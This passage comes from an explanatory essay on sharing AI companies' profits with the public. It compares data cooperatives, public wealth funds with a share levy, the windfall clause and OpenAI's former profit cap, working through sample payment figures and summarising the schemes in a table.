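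A cooperative may also have little profit to share. If its data is one of a thousand sources that a developer could use, the developer will pay little for it. Members would earn more from records that nobody else has.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of citizens. Norway's fund, which began with oil revenue, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians already have a small stake in most of the big technology companies. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend.

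Sam Altman proposed an American version in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Companies above a certain value would pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares to a fund, and every adult citizen would get a portion. Anthropic, worth about $1.4 trillion at its offering price, would have paid about $35 billion in the first year, or $140 for each of some 250 million adults. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years.

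The government could enforce this like any other tax, and citizens would benefit even if profits never became extreme. The difficulties are political. Alaska's constitution protects the money in its fund but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, which the state supreme court allowed. A government with a large stake in AI companies would also lose money whenever its safety rules reduced their profits. An independent manager could ease that conflict of interest, though voters who depend on the dividend might still resist strict rules.

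A fund that buys shares on the market avoids the tax but pays today's price, so it gains only if AI companies do better than investors already expect. Neither kind of fund would necessarily have much control. Anthropic's founders, for example, would keep their majority of the general vote no matter how many ordinary shares the public owned.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. A company may agree more readily while such profits seem unlikely, since the promise costs it little at that point. The threshold is a share of world output, and the rate rises with profits. Suppose a company pays:

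- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output;
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%;
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10%;
- 50% on anything higher.

With world output at about $120 trillion, payments start at $120 billion of annual profit. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, so it would have owed 1% of $12 billion, or $120 million. A company that earned $3 trillion would owe

0.01 × $1.08 trillion + 0.20 × $1.8 trillion ≈ $371 billion

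A sum of $371 billion is about $45 for every person in the world. The proposal leaves open who should receive the money and how. A company could name a charity or pay individuals directly, but it would need to decide early, because people will argue much harder once the money is no longer hypothetical.

| Scheme | Trigger | Recipient | Enforcement | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Someone pays to use members' data | Members | Contracts and expulsion | Most data earns little, and members still lack chips |
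| Wealth fund with a share levy | A company's value passes a threshold | Every adult citizen | Tax law | The state profits from companies it regulates |
| Windfall clause | Profits pass 0.1% of world output | Open, ideally people worldwide | Contract | The company may escape its promise |

A windfall clause could benefit people outside the United States, which an American wealth fund would not. But a company with trillions of dollars in profit might be too powerful for any court to hold to a contract. It could also avoid the clause's profit threshold by splitting itself up or spending its profits on more chips. A fast-growing lab may show no profit for years.

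OpenAI has already tested a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit. It dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, before any investor's returns had come near the limit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not block the change. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The shares have given the Foundation money for grants, which the cap never did. The warrant works somewhat like a windfall clause, except that the recipient already holds a legal claim. Its weakness is that the Foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's, would have to enforce that claim.
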